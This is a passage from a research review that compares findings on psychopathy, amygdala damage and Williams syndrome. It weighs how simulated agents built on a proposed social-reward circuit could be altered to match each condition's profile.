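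A larger body of evidence suggests that there is a deficit in theory of mind. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of −0.126 between psychopathic traits and performance, equivalent to a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. Tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings gave similar results. In forensic and psychiatric samples alone, the correlation was −0.107 and not significant, but the confidence interval of −0.237 to 0.023 is compatible with either a modest deficit or none.

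Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. By the same method, Blair's study of 50 participants had roughly a 20 per cent chance. His null result rules out a severe impairment in psychopaths but not a mild one. A damaged agent that became slightly worse at predicting its companion's behaviour would therefore be a reasonable match.

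### One's own pain and another person's

If psychopaths were simply numb, they would react weakly to their own pain as well as to other people's. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, tested this in 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. While a scanner tracked blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity, the men looked at photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. Before each block of photographs, the researchers told them to imagine the situations happening either to themselves or to someone else.

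When the men imagined their own pain, the high scorers showed the usual pattern of activity. They responded more strongly than the low scorers in the anterior insula, a region active in both physical pain and empathy for pain. The right amygdala responded in all the groups. When the men imagined someone else's pain, the high scorers responded less in the insula and several other regions. Across the sample, higher Factor 1 scores went with weaker responses in the insula (r = −0.272) and the amygdala (r = −0.258). Each correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation between the men.

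In Byrnes's circuit, the agent's own pain bypasses the terms that produce social reward. Decety's result therefore fits damage to those terms, or low arousal that affects only social reward, better than a general dulling of responses to anything unpleasant. The result is weaker evidence against Blair's amygdala model, which mainly concerns learning, since a man may react normally to the thought of his own finger being crushed and still be slow to learn which tones predict a shock.

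Decety and colleagues also found that high scorers had more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when people expect a reward, while imagining another person's pain. They suggest that psychopaths may find this pleasurable. To model that pleasure, an experimenter would have to make the friend/enemy parameter negative, because low arousal can only weaken the response to suffering, not turn it into enjoyment. But the correlation between striatal activity and Factor 1 was only 0.212. Striatal activity is also not a direct measure of pleasure, and the researchers did not ask the men whether they enjoyed the pictures.

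### Able to empathise, but not by default

Meffert and colleagues (2013) distinguished psychopaths' ability to empathize from their tendency to do so unprompted. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, reports that the researchers scanned men with psychopathy and a control group in three conditions: watching clips of a hand being hurt, watching the clips while trying to imagine what the person felt, and experiencing the same events themselves. The researchers then measured how far the brain's response to the clips overlapped with its response to real pain.

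During ordinary viewing, the overlap was weaker in psychopaths than in controls. When the researchers asked them to imagine the other person's feelings, the overlap was similar in both groups. The review calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because the only evidence is brain activity. Yandell's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* presented the study more hopefully, suggesting that psychopathic criminals may be able to muster some empathy on request.

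Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found something similar in 67 people on probation or parole, using pictures of snakes, spiders, corpses and people crying. When participants just watched, the 15 with high psychopathy showed weaker responses than the other groups in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the left insula. When they were asked to increase their emotional response, no region was less active than in the other groups. Their response while trying was indistinguishable from the other groups' response while just watching.

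Fifteen people are too few to show that two responses are equal. Effort may also explain some of the increase, since activity rose in several regions when participants tried to reduce their emotions too. Shane and Groat compared the two kinds of effort directly. Across the whole sample, trying to increase emotion produced more activity in the left insula and amygdala than trying to reduce it, so effort is less likely to be the whole explanation. A purely social account is also harder to support because the pictures included snakes and spiders. The published comparison pools all the unpleasant pictures, so it does not show how much of the deficit came from the pictures of people.

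Decety's prisoners were also given instructions, but they still responded weakly to another person's pain. The wording of the instructions may explain why the results differ. Decety told participants whose pain to imagine, Meffert asked participants to focus on the person's experience, and Shane and Groat asked them to intensify whatever they felt. Possibly psychopaths can picture an injury to someone else without reacting to it, and react only when they deliberately try to feel something. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the three instructions in the same people.

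If instructions do restore the response, the experimenter should not delete a part of the circuit. An agent without the predictor that reads pleasure and displeasure could not recover it by trying. A better model would leave every part in place and make the circuit harder to set off. In Byrnes's circuit, that means changing the rule for the gate:

g = 1 if d + u > θ, and otherwise 0

Here d is the strength of the signal that another person is present, u is the extra attention the agent gives deliberately, and θ is the threshold. If d is 0.6 and θ is at its normal value of 0.5, the gate opens without deliberate attention. If θ is raised to 0.9, the gate stays shut unless an instruction adds enough deliberate attention. Adding 0.5, for example, brings the sum to 1.1 and opens the gate. Neither Byrnes nor Meffert proposes this rule, but it is a simple way to produce an agent that empathises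 only on request.

If the damage lowers arousal instead, instructions could still open the gate, but the response would remain weak unless deliberate effort also raised arousal. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of damage apart by temporarily rewarding the agent for attending to its companion's feelings and measuring the social reward separately from this added reward.

### Taking another person's view automatically

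The same gap between ability and habit appears in a task unrelated to pain. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes a task in which participants see a room with dots on its walls and a cartoon figure inside. The figure sees either the same number of dots as the participant or a different number. People usually take longer to report their own count when the figure's count differs, even though the figure is irrelevant to the question. Drayton and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathic prisoners lacked this interference, although they took the figure's perspective normally when the task required it.

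*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, takes Drayton's result to mean that psychopaths use other people's perspectives only when this helps them reach a goal. *Rational, emotional, or both?* similarly distinguishes deliberate from spontaneous processing, and cites evidence for this distinction in theory of mind, emotional empathy and moral evaluation.

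Byrnes's reward formula does not predict Drayton's result, because his circuit responds only to feelings. Low arousal would not change the count. A weak social attention reflex might explain the result, since an agent that seldom turns towards other people would miss both what they see and what they feel. That explanation would favour placing the damage early in the circuit.

Reduced spontaneous perspective-taking could also be learned. An agent that gets almost no reward from other people's happiness has little reason to keep track of them, and might stop even if its attention is undamaged. The experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by testing the agent repeatedly as it develops. A faulty reflex should reduce spontaneous perspective-taking from the start, while a learned habit of ignoring others should appear gradually.

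### How large is the empathy deficit?

The experiments above compare small groups on particular tasks, whereas Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled 477 records, covering 142,692 people, in a meta-analysis of psychopathy, antisocial behaviour and empathy. In samples with higher psychopathy, affective empathy was lower by 0.40 standard deviations and cognitive empathy by 0.22. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in the high-psychopathy samples has less affective empathy than about 66 per cent of the comparison group, and less cognitive empathy than about 59 per cent.

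Antisocial groups showed the reverse, with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (0.43) than in affective empathy (0.11). An experimenter who used prisoners in general as the clinical comparison would therefore be testing against the wrong profile. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, also found reduced affective empathy in psychopathy, though the size of the deficit varied widely between studies.

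Larsen, McLaren, Griffiths and Jalava (2025) reject even this modest account. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises their review of 66 studies that used versions of Hare's checklist and tested empathy or emotion recognition. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89 per cent were not statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy, and they object to courts treating a high score as proof that someone does.

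Their objection to the word "lack" is sound, because a difference of 0.40 standard deviations leaves many high scorers with ordinary empathy. But counting significant results is a poor way to estimate a small effect, because small studies usually fail to detect it. If psychopathy made no difference, about 5 per cent of the tests should be significant by chance, but 11 per cent were. Selective analysis could account for some of the excess, as Larsen and colleagues suspect.

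Larsen and colleagues' most awkward finding for the usual view is that high-powered studies had a higher share of null results than low-powered ones, 89 per cent against 81. A real effect should produce the opposite pattern. However, the count combines affective empathy with cognitive empathy and face recognition, which are not expected to show the same deficit. Larsen and colleagues did not pool the effects because more than a third of the studies lacked the necessary statistics. Campos's average is the better estimate of the effect's size, but incomplete reporting may have inflated it.

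Radecki's study of 804 prisoners is large enough to avoid some of these problems. The men filled in a questionnaire that measured empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in trouble, and perspective-taking. Those with high psychopathy scored lower on both, but only the difference in concern remained after controlling for the overlap between the two scales. Higher Factor 1 scores were associated with lower concern, and higher Factor 2 scores with lower perspective-taking. PsyPost describes a similar split in another study, which linked callousness to weak affective empathy and antisocial traits to weak cognitive empathy.

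Performance tests show a less clear division. Song and colleagues found that theory of mind had a slightly stronger negative correlation with Factor 1 traits (−0.130) than with Factor 2 traits (−0.112). The questionnaire measures how readily people say they adopt another's point of view in daily life, while most of Song's tests measure whether they can. Self-reports also depend on honesty, which is a problem with people who score high for lying. An experimenter should measure both readiness and ability, by recording how often the agent takes its companion's situation into account and how accurately it does so when asked.

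Broader mental abilities seem less impaired. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of tests of planning, self-control and memory, found small deficits overall but traced them to lifestyle and antisocial traits. The interpersonal and emotional traits (Factor 1) were not linked to deficits and were sometimes linked to better performance. An agent that became callous because it could no longer plan would therefore not match Factor 1.

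### Fear, faces and moral judgement

Shane and Groat cite several studies in which psychopaths showed weaker aversive conditioning, startled less and reacted less to approaching punishment. They also cite reviews that found no relation between psychopathy and emotional response in some studies and a positive one in others. The callous boys' low fear scores and the weak response to pictures that included snakes suggest a general deficit. Decety's finding of a normal response to imagined personal pain suggests otherwise.

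On balance, the evidence favours some reduction in fear over a fault confined to social reward. This supports Blair's amygdala model but does not rule out low arousal as an explanation.

Blair also expected psychopaths to have particular trouble recognising fear and sadness in others. Jones and colleagues list several studies that support him. An earlier meta-analysis that Song and colleagues discuss found poorer recognition of emotions, but the problem was not specific to fear or sadness. Byrnes's circuit could produce a general deficit like this, because the agent learns to read others' feelings from its own, and an agent that rarely felt strong emotions would have less to learn from.

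Later research also complicates Blair's finding that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, studies that separate judgement from choice suggest that psychopaths may recognise what is moral but not act on it. An agent with this pattern could correctly predict which actions its companions will condemn and still choose them. Because the human evidence is mixed, the moral/conventional test is a poor basis for rejecting a circuit, whichever way the agent answers.

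### What brain scans add

Researchers mostly don't know where the brains of people with psychopathy differ, which makes it harder to compare a simulated part with a patient. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of a region near the midline of the frontal lobes that features in several theories of the condition. The reported relationships between this region and psychopathy were mostly null. Griffiths, Jalava and Larsen worked on both this review and the one on empathy, so the two critiques are not independent.

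Findings on the amygdala, on which Blair's later model depends, are also inconsistent. Decety and colleagues found a weaker amygdala response to others' pain in men with high Factor 1 scores. Shane and Groat found no group difference in the amygdala, which was one of the few regions where their high scorers did respond to unpleasant pictures. A study of 200 young adults, described by Decety and colleagues, linked interpersonal traits to a weaker amygdala response to fearful faces and lifestyle traits to a stronger response to angry faces, a pattern that a single setting for "amygdala strength" would not reproduce.

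It is also unclear whether findings in men apply to women. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that psychopathy scores in female prisoners were not significantly related to the overall brain response to pain, but were related to how activity in different regions rose and fell together. That pattern is harder to represent as damage to a single part.

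Radecki and colleagues found that the high-psychopathy group had a larger total cortical surface, by 0.39 standard deviations, and the difference was significant in 65 of 360 regions. Average thickness did not differ. The researchers had expected psychopaths to have less cortex, because an earlier meta-analysis had found reduced grey matter, but that analysis had pooled only 519 people from small and varied samples. Surface area predicted about 8 per cent of the variation in Factor 1 among men whose data the researchers had held back. Neither surface area nor thickness predicted the men's answers about empathy.

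A region with a larger surface does not necessarily work better, so the result does not contradict every theory of a functional fault. But it gives experimenters no reason to model psychopathy by shrinking a module. For now, it is safer to match the behaviour seen in psychopathy than the brain anatomy.

### The profile to match

In the table, "firm" means large or pooled samples support the direction of the finding, even if the difference is modest. "Mixed" means there is good evidence both for and against the finding, and "weak" means the finding rests on few studies or a doubtful inference.

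| Feature | Finding in psychopathy | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy and concern | Modestly reduced, not absent | Firm | Campos and colleagues and Radecki and colleagues agree; Larsen and colleagues dispute it |
| Theory of mind when asked | Mostly spared, with a small deficit | Firm | Pooled results from Song and colleagues |
| Planning and self-control | Spared in Factor 1, slightly reduced in Factor 2 | Firm | Meta-analysis of executive functions |
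| Brain response to others' pain | Reduced in men | Mixed | Decety and colleagues found it; the study of female prisoners did not |
| Empathic response on instruction | Near normal in some studies | Mixed | Meffert's result conflicts with Decety's |
| Fear and learning from threat | Often reduced | Mixed | Many positive studies, but also null and reversed results |
| Recognising emotions in faces | Somewhat impaired | Mixed | Disagreement over size and over which emotions |
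| Amygdala response | Reduced in some tasks | Mixed | Depends on the task and on the traits measured |
| Telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention | Impaired in Blair's early tests | Mixed | Later studies suggest that psychopaths can recognise moral matters |
| Spontaneous perspective-taking | Reduced | Weak | Few direct tests, chiefly Drayton's |
| Response to imagined personal pain | Normal or stronger | Weak | Rests mainly on Decety's prisoners |
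| Pleasure at others' pain | Possibly increased | Weak | Inferred from activity in the striatum |
| Reduced cortex | Not found in the largest sample | Weak | Radecki and colleagues found a larger surface |

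## Amygdala damage: what changes in social behaviour and what does not

In Blair's later model, psychopathy stems from a faulty amygdala, but brain scans have not settled whether people with psychopathy have one. People who have lost the amygdala to disease provide a more direct test. If the model is right, they should learn poorly from threats and be unmoved by other people's distress. Many of them have trouble with threats, but there is little sign that they become callous.

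The best-studied patients have Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic condition that scars the skin and vocal cords and can gradually calcify the amygdala on both sides of the brain. According to Knowable Magazine's *A social compass in the brain*, researchers know of only about 100 cases worldwide, so most studies have a handful of participants.

### Patient SM

The most famous patient is SM, an American woman whose amygdalae had almost entirely calcified when researchers described her in 1994. She could not recognise fear in other people's faces, though she had no trouble recognising whose faces they were. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces but not a frightened one. *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) found that damage to the amygdala on only one side of the brain was not enough to impair recognition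 of fear.

Ten years later, in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues (2005) traced SM's difficulty recognising fear to where she looked. She did not spontaneously look at people's eyes, so she missed the information there. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally.

SM therefore still knew what fear looks like, but she did not look at people's eyes for signs of it. Deleting the part of an agent that reads others' feelings would be the wrong way to model her damage, as it would be for psychopaths who empathise on request. An experimenter could instead weaken whatever directs the agent's attention to the eyes, then force the agent to look at its companion's eyes and see whether its accuracy at recognising fear recovers.

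SM also showed very little fear herself. She told researchers that she hated snakes and spiders, but when they took her to an exotic pet shop, she happily held a snake for three minutes, and they had to stop her from touching larger, more dangerous ones. Haunted houses and horror films did not frighten her either. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that she still hated snakes without having the reaction that normally goes with it.

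Carbon dioxide did frighten SM. Inhaling it makes the blood more acidic, which the brain treats as a sign of suffocation. Earlier research had shown that the mouse amygdala detects the gas directly, so Justin Feinstein and colleagues expected patients without an amygdala to stay calm. They asked SM, two other patients and 12 healthy volunteers to inhale 35 per cent carbon dioxide through a mask, as Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* describes. All three patients panicked, but only three of the volunteers did, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). If patients and volunteers were equally prone to panic, a split this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

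The result fits Byrnes's view that the amygdala helps the brain learn what is dangerous while other structures supply the innate reaction. A simulated agent without an amygdala module should therefore still find suffocation unpleasant. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, arguing that people don't need an amygdala to feel fear or perceive it in others, and that the amygdala is more likely a sentinel for learning about threat and reward.

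Patients with damage to both amygdalae also rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do. This fits Byrnes's circuit, which predicts that these patients lose the learned sense that someone is intimidating. But they may give these ratings only because they miss warning signs in strangers' eyes, in which case we learn nothing further about the circuit from the ratings.

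### Do the patients become callous?

Research on fear supports Blair's model. The review *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* calls the parallels between psychopathy and amygdala damage striking, and lists four abnormalities found in both: a weaker startle response to threat, less sweating before an expected punishment, poor aversive conditioning and poor recognition of fearful faces. However, none of the four is a measure of whether a person cares about other people.

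Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, tested something closer to callousness by letting participants choose whether to empathise. They compared 21 patients with amygdala damage, 22 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. The amygdala patients were about as willing as the others to share another person's feelings and to work out what those feelings were. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that amygdala damage may not produce the callousness and lack of caring associated with psychopathy.

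The study is large for this field, but it could easily have missed a modest deficit. Affective empathy in psychopathy is reduced by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, and a comparison of 21 patients with 24 healthy people has only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the amygdala were essential for caring, we would expect the patients to be severely callous, and the result is evidence against that. The study also measured whether people chose to empathise, which is different from whether they would help.

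*Social motives in a patient with bilateral selective amygdala lesions* tested how one woman preferred to divide rewards between herself and others. Her answers classed her as prosocial, and her score did not differ from those of healthy participants. However, she differed from them in aiming for the largest combined payoff and caring less about an equal split. SM once told researchers that she had given her only coat and scarf to a homeless man in midwinter.

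Amygdala damage may still change what empathy feels like. *The emotional cost of caring* (Zhao, 2026) links amygdala lesions to less unpleasantness when sharing another person's feelings. If so, a patient might approach a suffering stranger because the encounter is less upsetting, without being any more compassionate. Blair's model also predicts that distress becomes less aversive, but it does not explain why the patients remain willing to engage with it.

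In the simplified equation for Blair's model, destroying the amygdala units sets their responsiveness, h, to zero, which should erase the learned aversion to hurting people at any age. This should happen even if, as Blair could argue, calcification begins later in life than psychopathy, so these patients had time to learn that hurting people is bad. To account for kind patients, the model needs either another place to store moral learning or a fault in psychopathy that distorts the amygdala's signals without eliminating them.

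Deleting the amygdala module from a simulated agent is a useful test of a proposed circuit. If the agent becomes callous, it may resemble someone with psychopathy, but the model has failed to predict what happens to people who lack an amygdala. Byrnes's circuit fits the evidence from these people better if the predictor that detects other people's pleasure and displeasure lies outside the amygdala, but he leaves its location open.

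### When only part of the amygdala is damaged

The largest known group of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease lives in Namaqualand, South Africa. Jack van Honk and colleagues have spent two decades studying a few women there whose damage is confined to the basolateral amygdala, which in rats helps weigh the consequences of an action. Their central-medial amygdala, which controls fast reactions such as freezing and fleeing, still works.

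Van Honk's team expected these women to be fearless like SM, but found heightened fear responses and high rates of anxiety. One explanation is that the basolateral part normally restrains the central-medial part. As an illustration, suppose a threat excites the central-medial part by 5 units and the basolateral part reduces this by 3, leaving a response of 2. Losing only the basolateral part would raise the response to 5, while losing both parts would lower it to 0. This would explain how partial damage can have the opposite effect to complete damage.

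Findings from a pair of German twins with more extensive damage fit this explanation. Calcification had destroyed the whole basolateral amygdala and most of the rest of the amygdala in both women. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* found less anxious behaviour in them than in 17 healthy women. Researchers know of nobody with damage to the central-medial part alone, so they cannot complete the comparison. A simulation could easily supply that case if the model has at least two amygdala modules.

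### Learning whom to trust

In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*, Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019) tested whether five of the South African women could learn from how other people treated them. In each round of a trust game, the participant received 10 units of money and sent at least one to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner returned some of it. Each participant played 26 rounds with a generous partner and 26 with a selfish one.

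The 17 healthy women learned to send more to the generous partner, averaging 7.51 units against 4.14 for the selfish one. The patients averaged 5.33 and 5.15 respectively, and showed no significant change over the game. At the end, though, they rated their trust in the generous partner at 63 out of 100 and in the selfish partner at 35. The ratings varied a lot, but they suggest that the patients had some idea which partner was better and did not act on it.

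Rosenberger and colleagues also ran a version without a partner, in which participants bought raffle tickets from a winning box and a losing box. The patients learned to buy more from the winning box, going from 5.6 tickets in the first round to 9.8 in the last. They did not learn to avoid the losing box, whereas healthy women cut their purchases there from 7.7 tickets to 2.2. The patients could therefore learn from wins in the raffle, but with a partner they failed to learn from either good or bad treatment.

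To reproduce the patients' behaviour in the trust game with Byrnes's circuit, an experimenter could prevent experience with a partner from affecting the agent's choices through the friend/enemy parameter, while leaving the agent able to report who has been generous. Setting the parameter to "friend" for everyone would not explain why the patients sent less to the generous partner than healthy women did.

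### Choosing for other people

Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues had earlier tested the same group in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*. The patients played a trust game just once, with no chance to learn about their partner. They invested nearly twice as much as healthy participants but expected just as little money back, so they were not being naive. Rosenberger and colleagues think altruism is the more likely explanation.

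Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found nearly the reverse. They asked five patients and 16 healthy women to name eight people, from the person closest to them (distance 1) to a stranger (distance 100), and decide how much money to share with each. The patients gave less overall, and their generosity declined more sharply with distance. A common formula for this decline is

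V(D) = V₀ / (1 + kD)

where V(D) is the amount a person would give at distance D, V₀ is the amount they would give at distance zero and k is the rate of decline. If k is 0.02, somebody at distance 50 receives half of V₀, and if k is 0.10, they receive a sixth. These values of k are illustrative. An experimenter could fit the same formula to an agent's choices and compare its V₀ and k with the patients'.

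Since November 2025, Kalenscher and van Honk have been testing whether the decline depends on giving up money. In their new task, participants squeeze a handle, and a harder squeeze earns more money for someone else. People without amygdala damage squeeze harder for loved ones than for strangers. The South African women squeezed equally hard for both. The results are unpublished.

In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher suggests that patients struggle to weigh their own interests against other people's, and so fall back on simple habits. In a trust game, the habit might be to assume that others are trustworthy, while in the sharing task it is to keep the money unless the recipient is someone very close to them. This explanation does not fit the one-off trust game well, because the patients who played it did not expect their partners to return more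 money. A theory that allows a different habit for each task can also explain almost any result unless the habits are specified in advance.

The patients' moral judgements are more consistent. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) asked five patients whether they would kill one person to save others. Healthy participants often said yes, but the patients refused even when thousands of lives were at stake. Some explained that causing harm "hurts too much". Van Honk and colleagues argue that the patients judge the act itself and fail to weigh its consequences. Whether or not this explanation is correct, the patients' answers show a reluctance to harm others.

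Healthy rats often prefer an option that feeds both themselves and another rat to one that feeds only themselves. Kalenscher's team found that rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala lost this preference. In people, however, *Social and economic decision-making in Urbach-Wiethe Disease* (Fourie, 2020) found no significant difference between six patients and 20 healthy participants in choices that affected someone else's money. Patients may therefore still be able to learn to choose well for another person after damage that stops them from learning how to treat an untrustworthy partner.

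### A contrast: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people evaluate rewards and choose between them. Damage there seems to more directly reduce what patients do for others. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 patients with damage to this region, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one that paid out 75 per cent of the time and one that paid out 25 per cent of the time. They earned money for themselves in some blocks, money for an anonymous person in others, and worthless points in the rest.

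The patients with ventromedial damage chose the better symbol 57 per cent of the time when playing for the other person, which was not significantly better than guessing. They did better when nobody benefited. Neither comparison group showed this drop, so a general difficulty with learning symbols does not fully explain the patients' results.

The researchers described the learning with the rule

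Q′ = Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the expected value of a symbol, r is the outcome, Q′ is the updated value and α is the learning rate. If Q is 0.5 and the symbol pays out 1, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate to 0.65, while a rate of 0.1 raises it only to 0.55. The patients had a lower learning rate after good outcomes for the other person than after good outcomes that benefited nobody. Damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area within the region, was particularly associated with this pattern. An experimenter could imitate it by lowering one learning rate without changing the reward function.

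The supplementary results from Gueguen and Cutler (2025) are a reason for some caution about the social deficit. When playing for the other person, patients with ventromedial damage were not significantly less accurate than patients with damage elsewhere, so the evidence for a deficit comes from how accuracy changed between recipients. The patients' answers to an empathy questionnaire were also similar to those of both comparison groups, so a test battery that relied on self-report would have missed the deficit.

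Patients with ventromedial damage are also less willing to work for others. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* estimated how quickly physical effort reduced the value of a reward. When the reward went to someone else, it lost value about 2.2 times as fast for these patients as for patients with damage elsewhere, but the two groups were nearly identical when working for themselves. The effect depended on the exact location of the damage, with medial damage making patients less prosocial and lateral damage making them more so.

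In moral dilemmas, the South African women with basolateral damage reject sacrificing one person to save several unusually often. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) notes that patients with ventromedial damage are more willing than healthy people to make that sacrifice. Although these opposite effects look like a double dissociation, the paper also found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, reject such sacrifices unusually often. An agent that refuses to sacrifice anyone could therefore have a fault in either its basolateral amygdala or its hippocampus.

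Ventromedial damage resembles psychopathy more than amygdala damage does, at least in how patients act towards others. But the findings that Deming and colleagues reviewed were mostly null, so ventromedial damage is still an uncertain guide to where the fault in psychopathy lies.

### Age at damage and differences between patients

Urbach-Wiethe disease is present from birth, but the amygdala damage can develop later. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease*, describe a 19-year-old man with the condition who had no significant calcification, and note that calcification is more common in older patients. SM's damage began very early in life. The South African women's calcification has progressed over time, so they learned about other people partly while the amygdala still worked and partly as it was failing.

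The age at which the amygdala is damaged may affect what a patient loses. The review of research on prejudice reports that people who lose the amygdala later in life recognise fearful faces normally, perhaps because they learned to do so while it still worked. But the patient in *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions*, who acquired damage to both amygdalae and nearby tissue, recognised fearful faces poorly. The patient also felt less shame in social situations and had trouble telling normal behaviour from a social violation. The paper suggests that the amygdala helps people notice such violations but does not itself generate shame or guilt.

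The timing of damage also seems to matter in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to this region or the nearby orbitofrontal cortex before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour and repeated failure to correct it.

*Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* notes that monkeys with amygdala lesions still show social and emotional behaviour, but often in the wrong context. This looks more like the South African women's inflexibility than a loss of social feeling. The effect of hippocampal damage on the neighbouring amygdala can depend heavily on age at injury. *Life and Death of Immature Neurons* (Chareyron, Banta Lavenex and colleagues, 2021) compared monkeys given hippocampal lesions about two weeks after birth with monkeys given them as adults. Both groups had about 70 per cent more mature neurons than normal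 in the paralaminar nucleus, a small part of the amygdala. Only the monkeys injured as newborns also had 40 per cent more in the much larger lateral and basal nuclei. The paralaminar nucleus had 40 per cent more immature neurons than normal after early damage and 30 per cent fewer after adult damage.

These neuron counts suggest that a young brain may reorganise around an injury in ways that a simulation would not reproduce if it only deleted one module and let the others learn as usual. The counts do not show how the monkeys behaved.

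Patients with similar damage also differ from each other. *Memory and Self* describes wide variation among people with Urbach-Wiethe disease. In Kalenscher's sharing task, one of the five patients gave little even to her closest friend, while the others were still generous to people close to them. With so few patients, one person can noticeably shift the average. The trust, moral and sharing studies drew patients from the same small community, so they are not fully independent.

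A dash in the table means that the studies described here provide no clear result. The first column of results includes SM and groups whose damage was not limited to the basolateral amygdala.

| Function | SM and other amygdala patients | Basolateral damage only | Ventromedial prefrontal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fear in faces | Impaired in SM, but normal when told to look at the eyes | Spared | – |
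| Recognising whose face it is | Spared in SM | – | – |
| Fear of outside threats | Greatly reduced in SM | Heightened | – |
| Panic after inhaling carbon dioxide | Spared in three patients | – | – |
| Judging strangers | Rated as unusually approachable and trustworthy | – | – |
| Willingness to empathise | No clear loss in 21 patients | – | – |
| Self-reported empathy | – | – | Spared |
| Adjusting to a partner's past conduct | – | Lost | – |
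| Learning from one's own losses | Poor aversive conditioning | Impaired in the raffle | – |
| Learning to win money for someone else | – | No significant loss | Impaired |
| Generosity or effort for others | Prosocial in one patient tested | Higher or lower, depending on the task | Less effort for others |
| Sacrificing one person to save many | – | Consistently refused | Accepted more often than normal |

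## Williams syndrome: strong social approach with high non-social anxiety

Psychopathy and amygdala damage mostly take abilities away, whereas people with Williams syndrome have an unusually strong interest in others. An experimenter can make almost any agent more sociable by raising a social reward, so matching the friendliness alone would prove little. A good model also has to explain why people with the syndrome have strong fears of things other than people and struggle to keep the friends they seek.

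### Keen to meet people, bad at keeping friends

People with Williams syndrome have an average IQ of 50 to 60 and are gregarious and drawn to strangers, according to Järvinen and Bellugi (2013) in *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?* Researchers often measure attraction to strangers by showing participants photographs of strangers and asking how willing they would be to approach each one. On such a test, Hoeft, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping Genetically Controlled Neural Circuits of Social Behavior and Visuo-Motor Integration*, found average scores of 17.6 for people with Williams syndrome and 7.8 for controls. The difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly three times the size of the loss of affective empathy in psychopathy.

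The friendliness of people with Williams syndrome can be dangerous. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* describes a study in which people with the syndrome chose to approach untrustworthy faces more often than controls of the same age did.

*Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* (Haas and Smith, 2015) reports that people with Williams syndrome also look at faces for longer than controls and are slower to look away. But they may not be quicker to notice people. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study led by Kleberg that found reduced orienting to other people's eyes. An experimenter should therefore record both how quickly an agent turns towards a companion and how long it keeps looking.

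Seeking company doesn't reliably lead to friendship. Järvinen and Bellugi write that people with Williams syndrome eagerly start social contact but lack the skill to sustain a conversation and make friends. Haas (2012) also lists a reduced ability to form relationships as part of the typical profile.

### Afraid of noise, storms and needles

In *Anxiety Disorders in Williams Syndrome Contrasted with Intellectual Disability*, a meta-analysis covering 391 people with Williams syndrome, Royston, Howlin and colleagues (2016) estimated that 48 per cent had at least one anxiety disorder, with a wide confidence interval of 26 to 70 per cent. Specific phobias affected 39 per cent and generalised anxiety 10 per cent, but social anxiety affected only 1 per cent. Among young people whose intellectual disability had other causes, the rate of anxiety disorders was 12 per cent, so intellectual disability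 alone does not explain the higher rate in Williams syndrome.

Noise was the most common phobia, followed by blood, injury and injections. In a sample of 119 children described in *Addressing fears of children with Williams syndrome*, 27.7 per cent had a phobia of loud noises. *Anxiety in Young Children with Williams Syndrome* reports that anxiety disorders seem to become more common between late childhood and adulthood.

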